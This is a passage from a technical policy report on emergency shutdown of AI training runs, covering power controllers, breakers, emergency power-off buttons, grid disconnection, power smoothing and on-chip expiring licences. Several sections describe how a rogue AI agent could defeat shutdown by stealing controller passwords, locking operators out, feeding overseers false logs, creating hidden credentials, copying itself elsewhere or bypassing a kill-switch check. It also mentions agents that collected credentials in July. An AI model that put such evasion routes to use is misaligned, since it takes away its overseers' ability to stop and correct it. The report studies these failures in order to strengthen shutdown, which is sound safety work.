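Attacks are a more serious objection, because a single break-in could defeat both routes. NVIDIA's power-management software runs on Kubernetes and stores the controllers' passwords as Kubernetes secrets. Agents with the kind of access OpenAI's agents gained in July could obtain the password for every controller the software manages. Redfish lets an administrator manage the controller's user accounts, so an intruder with sufficient rights could lock the operator out. The standard also includes an optional connection that lets software on the server itself reach the controller, so the two are not always fully separate.

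A developer can remove much of this risk by taking two steps. The first is to keep the power-off software and its passwords on machines that neither the training cluster nor its administrators' everyday accounts can reach. The second is to disable the connection between each server and its own controller. The power-management software only needs to set power limits, so where the controllers support it, the software should have its own accounts that cannot switch servers off or change other accounts. The developer should also test this setup by switching off a few hundred servers at once, which would provide the timings that manufacturers do not publish.

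## Cutting the electricity

A chip cannot compute without power, whatever state its software is in. Cutting the power is therefore the most dependable way to stop a run, provided the operator cuts it in the right place. A data centre cut off from the utility line can keep running for days on its own backup supply, but opening a breaker close to the servers stops them in a fraction of a second.

### From the utility line to the chip

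Electricity reaches a large site over a high-voltage line. A substation lowers the voltage, and switchgear sends the power through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to the rows and racks. Power supplies in the racks or servers convert it to the low voltages that chips need. Some sites also have their own power plant, usually gas turbines.

The UPS covers the gap between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes three designs in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (January 2025). A central UPS of 2 to 5 megawatts switches a block of equipment to a bank of batteries. A decentralised design does the same with many units of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside the racks. A rotary UPS draws on a spinning flywheel and starts a diesel engine before the flywheel runs down.

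Barnes (2025), a consultant who handles environmental permits for data centres in Virginia and Maryland, says a typical backup generator supplies 2 to 3 megawatts. Backing up a full gigawatt would require 333 to 500 of them.

The times in the table are common design values, and individual sites can differ a lot.

| Where the circuit opens | What still supplies the servers | Typical time until they lose power |
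|---|---|---|
| Utility line | Batteries, then backup generators, or the site's own power plant | A day or more, until the fuel runs out |
| The site's own power plant | The grid, if the site has a connection; otherwise batteries and backup generators | No loss, or as above |
| Backup generators, with the grid already off | Batteries or flywheels | About 5 minutes on batteries, 10 to 30 seconds on flywheels |
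| Output of the central UPS, or a row or rack breaker | Batteries in the racks, if there are any | 1 to 5 minutes with rack batteries, otherwise milliseconds |
| Between the rack's batteries and the server | Capacitors in the power supply | 10 to 20 milliseconds |

The operator has to open the circuit between the last store of energy and the servers. If the racks have their own batteries, opening a row breaker achieves little in the first minutes. Many servers also have two separate feeds and keep running if only one is cut. If the grid supply is cut first, the loss of voltage starts the generators, so it is better to open the breakers that feed the servers and then lock out the generators.

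Breakers act quickly. In the incident that NERC reviewed, equipment on a 230-kilovolt line detected and cleared six faults, each within 42 to 66 milliseconds. A server has little energy left after the power is cut, because a 10-kilowatt machine uses only 200 joules if it runs for another 20 milliseconds.

Some training sites may have less backup power than assumed in the table. A run can resume from a checkpoint, so a developer may decide that hundreds of generators are not worth the money and back up only the storage, the network and the cooling. At such a site, cutting the utility line would stop the run within minutes. Planners would need the site's electrical drawings to confirm this before relying on it.

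### Emergency power-off

Many server rooms already have an emergency power-off button that acts downstream of the central batteries. It trips the breakers that feed the room's equipment, and usually its cooling as well. The button is there mainly to protect firefighters, who might otherwise have to spray water or work next to live cables.

In the United States, the relevant rules are in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most states adopt in some edition. The article is optional. A computer room that meets its conditions may use more convenient wiring, for example under a raised floor, but in return it must have a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment and the room's dedicated cooling. Authorised staff and firefighters must be able to reach the control easily. Where there is a UPS, the disconnect must also separate the battery from its load, which prevents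 the battery from powering a training run after the mains supply is cut.

Newer editions let critical facilities do without the remote button if they have an approved procedure for removing power, qualified people on hand at all times, and suitable fire detection and suppression. A data centre may also wire its rooms under the ordinary rules instead of Article 645. Officials therefore cannot assume that a site has a button.

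Operators guard emergency power-off buttons because one push cuts power to every server in the room. A visitor may mistake the button for a door release, or a technician may bump it with a ladder. Common protections include a hinged cover, an alarm that sounds when the cover is lifted, a key, or a requirement to hold the button down for several seconds. A delay of a few seconds hardly affects an AI emergency, but a missing key could.

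Each button covers one room or zone, so a gigawatt campus may have dozens. An operator could link them to a single control, but then one accident or one intruder could black out the whole campus. If the link runs over the building's computer network, an agent that has taken over that network might disable the link. A hard-wired circuit with a guard at the button avoids this problem, and staff can still open the breakers by hand if the circuit fails.

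### The Brown University escalation ladder

Everything so far assumes that the operator is willing to act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab released on 28 October, considers what US authorities could do if nobody at the company stops the system. It arranges the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs.

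| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
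| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network companies, the landlord of a shared data centre | One missed path is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

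Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive measure, and Colgan and colleagues call it "at best a weak backstop". They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. An agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court ruled.

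Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system would try to make all the higher rungs fail together. It could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, feed them false logs, or break into the software that would carry out the order. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and creates new credentials for itself, while the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The company that built the original model has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

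The paper deals with models in use, so its conclusions apply only partly to training. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. A training run on 100,000 accelerators has a known address and uses a large amount of electricity, which removes most of the difficulty of locating it. Backup power and the courts are just as much of an obstacle to cutting the electricity at a training site.

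RAND's Michael Vermeer considers a local cut-off trivial. His view is compatible with the white paper because he is describing what somebody inside the data centre can physically do, while Colgan and colleagues ask what an outside authority can compel. Rungs 4 and 6 both cut electricity, but the data-centre operator can open a breaker downstream of the batteries, while the utility can only open one upstream. Vermeer also told USA Today that companies might not use the switch. Shutting down a data centre exposes them to claims from every other customer in it, and he thinks it may be rational for them never to do so unless they are liable for the harm of not acting.

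### Data centres that ran on without the grid

The white paper's executive summary mentions two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, but does not name them. Several incidents in northern Virginia fit the description. A 2025 fire and a line fault in July 2026 are probably the closest matches, but this is an inference.

Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators* reports that a fire knocked out an electrical substation in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025. The data centres it served switched to diesel generators. They ran on backup power for "several days" in late June and early July, according to Virginia's environmental regulator, quoted in The BayNet. The fire cut off grid power, as a utility would under a disconnection order, but the generators kept the computers running.

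The other event was larger and much shorter. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, says that data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts then switched to backup power. This disturbed the voltage so much that another 1,099 megawatts of demand switched too. Demand on PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a net drop of about 3,800.

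After the line fault, these data centres' own protective equipment detected the disturbance and disconnected them from the grid. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes what happens inside: a switch operates within a fraction of one cycle of the current, the batteries take over, the generators receive a start signal, and computing continues. A utility that opened the line on purpose would set off the same sequence.

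### What an abrupt stop does to the grid

A grid has to generate as much power as its customers consume at every moment. When a large customer stops drawing power, the surplus speeds up the generators and the frequency rises above its normal value, 60 hertz in North America. Voltage also rises, because less power flows through the lines. If either rises too far, equipment disconnects to avoid damage, which can cause further failures.

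Training runs already cause large swings in demand on the grid during normal operation. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that tens of thousands of GPUs could raise or lower their consumption together, for instance when all of them waited for a checkpoint or when the whole job started or stopped, changing the data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes swings of up to hundreds of megawatts on its cloud, and warns that a regular swing could match the natural frequency of a turbine or a long transmission line and damage it. Cancelling a job on that scale therefore causes a sudden drop in demand on the grid, even if nobody opens a breaker.

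The best-documented sudden loss happened on 10 July 2024. NERC confirms that about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load was lost, but gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers the eastern half of the continent. PJM locates the loss in the utility Dominion's Virginia area. The incident began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, producing six faults in 82 seconds, during which the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

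Most of the loss came with the third fault, 16 seconds after the first, when about 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. Many data centres count disturbances, and a typical setting switches the site to backup power after three within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand.

Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* describes drastic action to prevent widespread blackouts. According to NERC's review, the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, too small a rise to cause concern, and settled after about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting equipment that supports it. The review is the better evidence because it includes the measurements, but NERC also warns in it that the risk will grow with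 the size of the losses. The July 2026 loss was two and a half times as large, and PJM brought its system back within limits in nine minutes, while the standard allows 30.

Stopping a single gigawatt site would therefore be well within what the eastern grid has already withstood. Scaling from the 2024 event, it would raise the frequency by about 0.03 hertz. A smaller grid, such as the one serving most of Texas, would react more strongly, and the voltage near the site could be a problem on any grid. Stopping ten such sites at once would remove 10,000 megawatts of demand, more than two and a half times the 2026 loss. Authorities planning for that would need to spread the stops over several minutes or choose sites on different grids.

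### Current rules for large loads

Grid authorities worry mainly that data centres will disconnect from the grid without being instructed to. In May 2026, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), a Level 3 alert, told grid companies to address the risks from computational loads, NERC's term for data centres and similar sites. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), the alert contains seven essential actions and 33 questions, with answers due by 3 August. Grid companies are to collect the sites' protection settings and ramp rates, which are how fast the sites' consumption can rise or fall.

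Power Magazine reports that Texas began applying ride-through requirements on 1 August 2026. These require large sites to stay connected to the grid during short disturbances. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for computational loads by the end of the year. PJM expects ride-through requirements in 2027.

These rules need not hinder an emergency stop, because a site can ride through a voltage dip and still switch off when its operator decides to. They could even help, because a grid operator that already knows a site's ramp rates and has a contact in its control room can prepare for a planned stop in minutes. Developers could agree the procedure with the grid operator when they apply for a connection.

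Texas has gone furthest in requiring curtailment equipment. Under section 39.170(a) of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, enacted in 2025, utilities must have a protocol for curtailing customers connected at transmission voltage, and must install any necessary equipment before a customer connects. This applies to loads connected after 31 December 2025, except critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. The law's 75-megawatt threshold applies to other provisions, although Utility Dive describes it as applying to this one.

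This authority applies only during firm load shed, when a grid is so short of electricity that utilities have to cut customers off. Utilities could not use it to stop a dangerous training run when supply is plentiful. The section does not specify how quickly the cut must take effect, and it requires utilities to coordinate with the customer where feasible.

The law also requires sites above the 75-megawatt threshold to disclose backup generation that can carry at least half their demand. In a shortage, the Texas grid operator can have the utility order these sites to curtail or to run on that backup. The law's purpose is not to stop computation, so a data centre that starts its generators has fully complied even though its training run continues. The disclosure would still be valuable in an AI emergency, because the grid operator could use it to identify sites that a disconnection would fail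 to stop.

### Power smoothing

To protect the grid and their own equipment, some operators keep accelerators drawing power when the real work pauses. Oracle does this in software, with a second process that shares each GPU with the training job:

1. The process repeatedly launches a tiny kernel and times how long it takes to complete.
2. A quick reply means that the GPU is idle, so the process fills the gap with small matrix multiplications.
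3. A slow reply means that the training job is busy again, so the process stops its filler work.

One reading might combine 100 of these launches, each with a limit of 25 microseconds, so it takes at most 2.5 milliseconds. The process needs about two readings, or 5 milliseconds, to react. Some newer NVIDIA racks have built-in smoothing, but Oracle says it lasts only one to two years, depending on use.

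If the operator kills only the training job, the smoothing process will detect an idle GPU and start filler work, multiplying matrices. The chip then computes nothing for the run, so the run can be in the halted state while the chip still draws a lot of power. Anyone judging by a power reading would conclude that the run was still going, and an operator under pressure might cut the electricity to a run that had already stopped.

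Oracle's filler process shares the GPU with the training job through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, so an operator who disables their common time-slice group freezes both. Power then falls as suddenly as it would without smoothing. Opening a breaker has the same effect.

Operators can use smoothing to stop a run quickly without a sudden drop in load on the grid. The operator ends the training job, uses filler work to hold the power level, and then reduces the filler over several minutes. The model gets no more training during this ramp because the job has already ended. Oracle built its tool for gaps between training steps, so an operator would have to add the ramp and test it before an emergency. The filler also has to stop automatically, or it will keep wasting a gigawatt of power.

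### Loss of cooling

Cutting power to the servers and cooling together is fairly safe, because the chips stop producing heat. It is riskier for the cooling to stop while the servers keep running. Large chillers often have no UPS backup and restart on generator power, so after a grid failure the servers may briefly run on batteries with reduced cooling. Cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage dips, and PJM (2026), in a presentation on similar events at crypto-mining sites, recommends better coordinating how the equipment rides through them.

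A dense rack overheats quickly if its cooling pumps fail. In a rack that draws 130 kilowatts and contains 30 litres of water, the standing water would warm by about 1 °C a second. Accelerators slow down when they get too hot and switch off if the temperature keeps rising, so the rack should stop within a minute or two.

Cutting the cooling is a poor way to halt a run, because chips would stop at different times, some would only slow down, and the heat could damage other parts. Cooling does limit how long a site can defy a disconnection order, because the run will not last long if the generators power the servers but not the chillers.

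### What survives a power cut

A power cut erases everything in memory, including any checkpoint not yet written to disk. Completed checkpoints survive, as do copies at other sites and any processes that agents have started elsewhere. Storage with a separate power supply may keep running.

Most of the hardware should work again afterwards. Servers are built to tolerate a loss of power, but ageing power supplies, fans and disks tend to fail when switched back on, so at a site with tens of thousands of servers, some will not restart. Turning everything on at once also causes a surge, so engineers restore power in blocks. NERC raises the same concern about the grid, where a large load that reconnects too quickly is as disruptive as one that disconnects.

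A training run can restart when power returns. Many servers have a setting that turns them on automatically, and the scheduler may then requeue the job as it would after any hardware failure. The operator should cancel the job and change the servers' power setting before restoring any power.

### An instant or a staged cut at a one-gigawatt site

Consider a site on the eastern US grid that draws 1,000 megawatts and has 600,000 accelerators working on one synchronous run. The comparison assumes that:

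- the operator has already cut the agents' outside connections and can open every breaker remotely, below any batteries;
- an accelerator waiting for a stalled collective operation draws half its normal power;
- cooling and other equipment rise and fall with the accelerators;
- a staged cut switches off 20 blocks of 50 megawatts, one every 15 seconds;
- ending the job in software takes 31 seconds, as it did on 8,192 GPUs, though it could take longer on this many.

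| | All breakers at once | Breakers in 20 stages | End the job, then ramp down with filler work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run halted after | About 1 second | 4 min 45 s | 31 s |
| Site without power after | About 1 second | 4 min 45 s | About 5 min 15 s |
| Largest sudden drop | 1,000 MW | 525 MW | 50 MW |

The staged cut does little to protect the grid. Opening the first breaker removes 50 megawatts, but it also stalls the collective operations, so the remaining load falls from 950 megawatts to 475 within seconds. Dividing the run into replicas like Meta's would not prevent this, because the surviving replicas also wait when one drops out. The 4 minutes and 45 seconds that the staging takes are mostly wasted, since the accelerators that still have power are only polling for data.

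Filler work gives the smallest drop in power and still halts the run in about half a minute. It is the best choice when the concern is the model's growing ability, because a half-minute delay hardly matters in that case. It also leaves time to save a checkpoint first, if the storage is fast enough. Without that checkpoint, a site that saves as often as Meta's run did loses up to 33 minutes of work, worth $660,000 at $2 per accelerator-hour.

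However, it depends on software running on the same servers as the job. If agents may have taken over those servers, the operator can't be sure that the job will end or that the filler is only filler, and should open all the breakers at once. The lost work matters little in that case, and the eastern grid has absorbed larger losses of load. The operator should call the grid's control room at the same time, or a minute before if the situation allows.

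A large on-site battery could allow an instant cut while still reducing the load on the grid gradually. When the servers lost power, the battery would start charging at 1,000 megawatts and reduce that steadily to zero over five minutes. It would absorb about 42 megawatt-hours, an average of 500 megawatts for a twelfth of an hour. Equipment that can absorb a full gigawatt within a fraction of a second would be the expensive part. The battery must also have no way to send power back to the servers.

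## Switches built into the chips

Every method described so far depends on a command reaching a scheduler, a management controller or a breaker. Some researchers have proposed accelerators that stop unless an outside party keeps renewing a signed permission. After an order to stop, the party would withhold renewal, and the chip would halt when its current permission expired, even if nobody could reach it. For AI accelerators this is still a proposal, and NVIDIA publicly opposes kill switches in its chips.

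### Command switches and expiring licences

Unlike a command switch, which stops a chip when a signal arrives, an expiring licence stops it when a signal fails to arrive. The chip works only while it holds a valid permission, and it stops if the permission runs out. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose a dead man's switch because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and disconnected from the internet. The same reasoning applies in a data centre with a known address. An agent that takes over the management network can block a power-off command. But if the chips need a licence that expires, blocking the network also blocks the next renewal, and the chips stop when the licence runs out.

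The agent would therefore want renewals to continue, which they will by default if software requests and signs them automatically. Somebody still has to tell the authorizer (the party that signs the licences) to stop signing, and expiring licences limit only the time between that instruction and the shutdown.

A lapsed licence stops the accelerators and prevents a restart on them, but programs that agents have started in the sandboxes can continue because they run on ordinary processors. The authorizer also has to withhold licences from any spare accelerators. Because a licence applies to a chip, not a run, every other job on that chip stops as well.

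### How Petrie's security blocks work

Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block performs a simple but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work. For example, it might do additions, or route packets of data left or right according to the first bit of the address. The licence works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and does not perform its part of the work.
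2. Each block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number for one-time use. The chip collects the nonces and sends them out, probably through its owner.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence for each nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
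5. Each operation that passes through the block reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence at about 10^-25, assuming a million chips that renew twice a day for five years. His multiplication is ten times too high, so the true chance is smaller. The block holds only a public key, so there is no secret on the chip to steal.

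A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which keeps a whole block under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The large number of blocks provides security because finding one weak point, which is usually enough for an attacker, isn't enough here. The attacker has to defeat a majority of the blocks without damaging the working logic around them.

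Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that one flaw would not unlock the whole chip. Some of these variants can't support short licences. A block that relies on a permanent counter instead of random numbers uses up one bit of write-once memory per licence. About 2,000 bits are enough for daily licences over five years, but hourly licences would need 44,000 bits and one-minute licences 2.6 million. Another variant uses no cryptography and needs licences that last about a month. On a mixed chip, the blocks with the shortest licences would stop the computation first, and those with longer licences would serve as a backup if somebody defeated the first group.

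### Firmware licences and guarantee processors

A year earlier, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) described a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that lists the chip it applies to, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, the firmware looks for a stored licence with a higher number than the last one used. If it finds none, the chip stops computing and requests more licences.

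Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months, a sturdier version six months, and deployment up to a year, compared with two to four years for a hardware version. NVIDIA's H100 already appeared to have the necessary features, including a check that stops owners from loading modified or outdated firmware. However, the mechanism depends on a few components that an owner with physical access might defeat.

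The firmware version is also less suitable for an emergency. An owner can store unused licences and run on them after the authorizer stops signing. Petrie proposes that regulators require a signed report from the chip, called an attestation, showing that earlier licences are used up before more are issued. The chip must also record each used licence permanently, and it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. With 100 bits and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. The chip can avoid this limit by sending a fresh random number with every request, as the later design does.

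A third approach, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), puts the enforcement in a single additional processor. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes this "guarantee processor", which would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. It could halt a run by blocking data once permission had expired. Because it monitors instructions, it might also be able to stop one job and leave another running, which simple licences cannot do. Petrie mentions similar control over individual workloads as future work for his security blocks.

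| | Firmware licence | Security blocks | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Existing firmware | Thousands of circuits across the chip | One extra processor in a sealed enclosure |
| What it measures | Clock cycles | Operations through each block | Instructions and data transfers |
| Main weakness | A few points of failure, stored licences | Needs new chips | One point of failure, unknown effect on speed |
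| Estimated development time | Up to 1 year | 2 to 4 years | 18 months to 4 years |

The estimates in the last row come from people who favour the idea or from surveys of their work. No chip company has published a schedule for any of the three.

### What exists today

Several components are already in use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they already own. H100s have counters for operations and data transfers, but Ansari considers them weak against a hostile owner because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

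The complete systems have been proposed but not built. Petrie's 2025 paper estimates the size of a security block from published circuits but reports no prototype or simulation. Ansari places on-chip metering in the third of four readiness categories, which covers mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

The closest working equivalent is a software system called Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026 and has deployed across its research infrastructure. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), every research job needs a registered number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before it answers a request from that job. Once somebody marks the job as stopped, Control Room denies permission and the model produces no more output. Output also stops if Control Room fails.

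The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* reports that, according to the company, its Control Room system takes at most 35 seconds to stop a model. The delay arises because the system caches permissions to handle the volume of requests. A cached permission is in effect a very short licence. But Control Room leaves the job's own code running, so a trainer could continue to update the weights from rollouts it had already collected. Control Room also depends on the software that serves the model, and an agent that took over that software might bypass the check.

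### The time limit

The worst case for an expiring licence is a chip that renews just before the order to stop. It can then run for the whole life of the new licence:

shutdown time ≤ d + L × (1 + e)

where d is the time the authorizer takes to stop signing, L is the longest life a chip's licence can have left, and e is the error of the chip's clock. The clock hardly matters. If it is slow by 100 parts per million, a one-day licence lasts less than 9 seconds too long.

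A licence measured in time requires a clock that the owner cannot stop or set back. Both of Petrie's designs avoid needing one by counting the chip's work, so they limit computation rather than time. His example licence for the firmware version allows 10^15 clock cycles. It would last 8 days at 1.4 gigahertz, the normal maximum of an A100, and 40 days at 288 megahertz, with the power brake on. The chip does the same amount of work either way, so the weights gain no extra training and the agents issue roughly the same number of commands. But if a government had been promised that the chips would be off within 8 days, they could still be running more than a month after that deadline.

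The security-block design needs a ceiling on the allowance. Each new licence adds to whatever allowance is left, so without a ceiling an owner could build up weeks of computation by repeatedly renewing idle chips. An owner could also hold back one signed licence and load it after the shutdown order, so the limit for an uncooperative owner has to include one extra renewal.

### What short licences cost

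The following comparison applies security blocks to a run on 100,000 accelerators. It assumes that:

- the accelerators work at a constant rate, so that an allowance corresponds to a fixed time;
- each chip renews halfway through its licence, back up to the full life and no further;
- each chip has 1,000 blocks and sends out 10 kilobytes of nonces per renewal, which is Petrie's rough figure;
- an idle cluster costs $200,000 an hour, and an interrupted run loses half the 33 minutes between checkpoints and takes 6.5 minutes to restart.

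| Licence life | One minute | One hour | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run after the authorizer stops signing | 1 minute | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Commands from 1,000 rollouts in that time | 6,000 | 360,000 | 8.6 million |
| Nonces sent out per day | 2.9 terabytes | 48 gigabytes | 2 gigabytes |
| Signatures per second | 3.3 million | 56,000 | 2,300 |
| Shortest outage that could stop the run | 30 seconds | 30 minutes | 12 hours |
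| Cost of a one-hour outage | $275,000 | Up to $175,000 | None |

Even one-minute licences need an average of about 270 megabits a second of traffic, which is little for a site of this size. Producing enough signatures is harder, because the authorizer should keep its private key inside specialised secure hardware, which is usually slower than an ordinary server. One signature could cover many nonces, but each block would then need a more complicated check.

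Confidentiality may be a bigger problem than bandwidth. Petrie acknowledges that sending out nonces could raise fears of data theft, especially at sites with no outside connection. Nonces and encrypted weights both look like random numbers. If licences lasted one minute, the nonces sent out each day would contain enough data to hold Argonne's 232-gigabyte checkpoint twelve times over. With daily licences, it would take almost four months to send out as much data as one checkpoint contains.

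Outages are the main argument for longer licences. Petrie recommends that licences last several days, so that staff have time to restore communication by satellite or carry new licences in on a storage device. If an authorizer serving a whole country failed, it would interrupt many runs at once, which could strain the grid unless expiry times were staggered between sites.

Daily licences are nearly useless against agents that are attacking other computers. They are more acceptable when the worry is the model's growing ability, because a day adds only about 0.7% to a 145-day run. Only the one-minute licence is about as fast as an ordinary software cancellation, which takes roughly 31 to 75 seconds.

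Longer licences are most useful for keeping a run stopped. In the security-block design, a power cut sets every allowance to zero. An authority that cuts the electricity at the servers and withholds new licences can stop the run in about a second, and the owner can't restart it by closing the breakers again. This works as well with one-day licences as with one-minute licences, unless the owner has held back a signed licence. It works less well with the firmware version, because a restarted chip can load a licence from its store.

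### Who holds the keys

Critics object that one organisation could disable everybody's chips. A government might use this power against a foreign rival or a company it disliked, and an authorizer that permanently lost its keys would leave every chip unusable. In his November 2026 column *Kill switch*, Sharma treats the possibility as a threat to national sovereignty, though he knows of no widely documented case in which a chipmaker acknowledged remotely disabling chips over an export violation.

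Petrie proposes keeping several backups of the keys and dividing the power to sign licences. For example, a licence might need signatures from two-thirds of an approved group of regulators. This protects against unauthorised licences better than against unauthorised stops. In a group of nine, six would have to sign, so any four could disable every chip by refusing. Getting four members to collude is harder than corrupting one, but that would not reassure a country that distrusts the whole group. Assigning separate groups to separate batches of chips would limit how many chips any one group could stop.

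A thief who steals the signing keys can issue unlimited licences, so the switch no longer stops anything. Requiring several signatures helps, as does giving each batch of chips its own key. The keys would also need better protection than the credentials that OpenAI's agents collected in July. A firmware update can replace a stolen key in the 2024 design, but the 2025 design has its public key wired into the silicon, so those chips would accept the thief's licences for as long as they work.

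### Tampering

An owner has physical access to the chip and may have years to try to unlock it. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly against a secret project to unlock more than 10,000 chips on a budget of about $1 billion. He also considers an openly hostile state, which might have people inside the companies that design and make the chips. To guard against this, he proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

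The switches may not need perfect protection against tampering. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that disables smuggled chips, but only to reduce their number, not to replace export controls. Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware, which shows inspectors that someone has interfered with it, as in nuclear inspections. That standard is reasonable for a treaty, but evidence found at the next inspection comes too late for an emergency shutdown.

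The need for physical security depends on who is resisting the shutdown. If a developer loses control of its own AI agents, the agents can attack software but can't take a chip apart unless they persuade a person to help, so well-protected firmware could be enough. A government that wants to stop an unwilling developer needs hardware that is much harder to tamper with.

### The time needed to replace existing chips

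Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a built-in switch, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. O'Gara and colleagues point out that manufacturers are meanwhile producing more and more chips without one.

Rapid growth in computing power would quickly reduce the share provided by chips without security blocks. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every 10 months. If that rate continued and all new chips had security blocks from some date onwards, chips without them would provide half of the total after 10 months and about 4% after four years. But the total would have grown 28-fold by then, and the 4% would still include every older chip in working order. Those older chips could easily be enough for a run on 100,000 accelerators, though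 it would be slower and use more electricity than a run on new chips.

A firmware update could add a switch to some older chips. The manufacturer would have to write and sign the update, because chips like the H100 reject firmware from anyone else, and owners would then have to install it. The fastest option therefore depends on NVIDIA's cooperation, or on a law that compels it.

### NVIDIA's opposition and OpenAI's support

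NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., stated the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*: "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." GamingOnLinux reported the statement in August 2025 in *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the company was under pressure from some US lawmakers, who wanted such controls, and from Chinese officials, who alleged that the chips already had them.

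Reber argues that a built-in switch is a permanent flaw that attackers will find. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with a government backdoor that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged trust. Reber accepts features like a phone's remote wipe because the user controls them, but he compares a hardware switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

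The Clipper Chip comparison is strongest against a hidden switch that acts on a command, since an attacker who learns the command can use it. Petrie's security blocks have a public purpose and do not respond to an "off" command, and a flaw in one block would not unlock the chip. A flaw in all of them could still stop legitimate work, and the parking-brake objection remains because someone other than the owner decides whether the chip runs. In 2021 NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs, and Petrie thinks this limit was probably harder to build than his firmware licence. It is a precedent only for the engineering, because owners did not need anyone's continuing permission to use the GPUs.

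NVIDIA has since moved closer to the lawmakers on tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, says company representatives told him privately they could meet the location requirements of the proposed Chip Security Act. NVIDIA did not confirm this. Shortly before congressional hearings in December 2026, it said it would require certain foreign cloud providers to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Location tracking does not stop a chip, but Foster plans a separate bill in 2027 that would make each advanced chip verify a licence before connecting.

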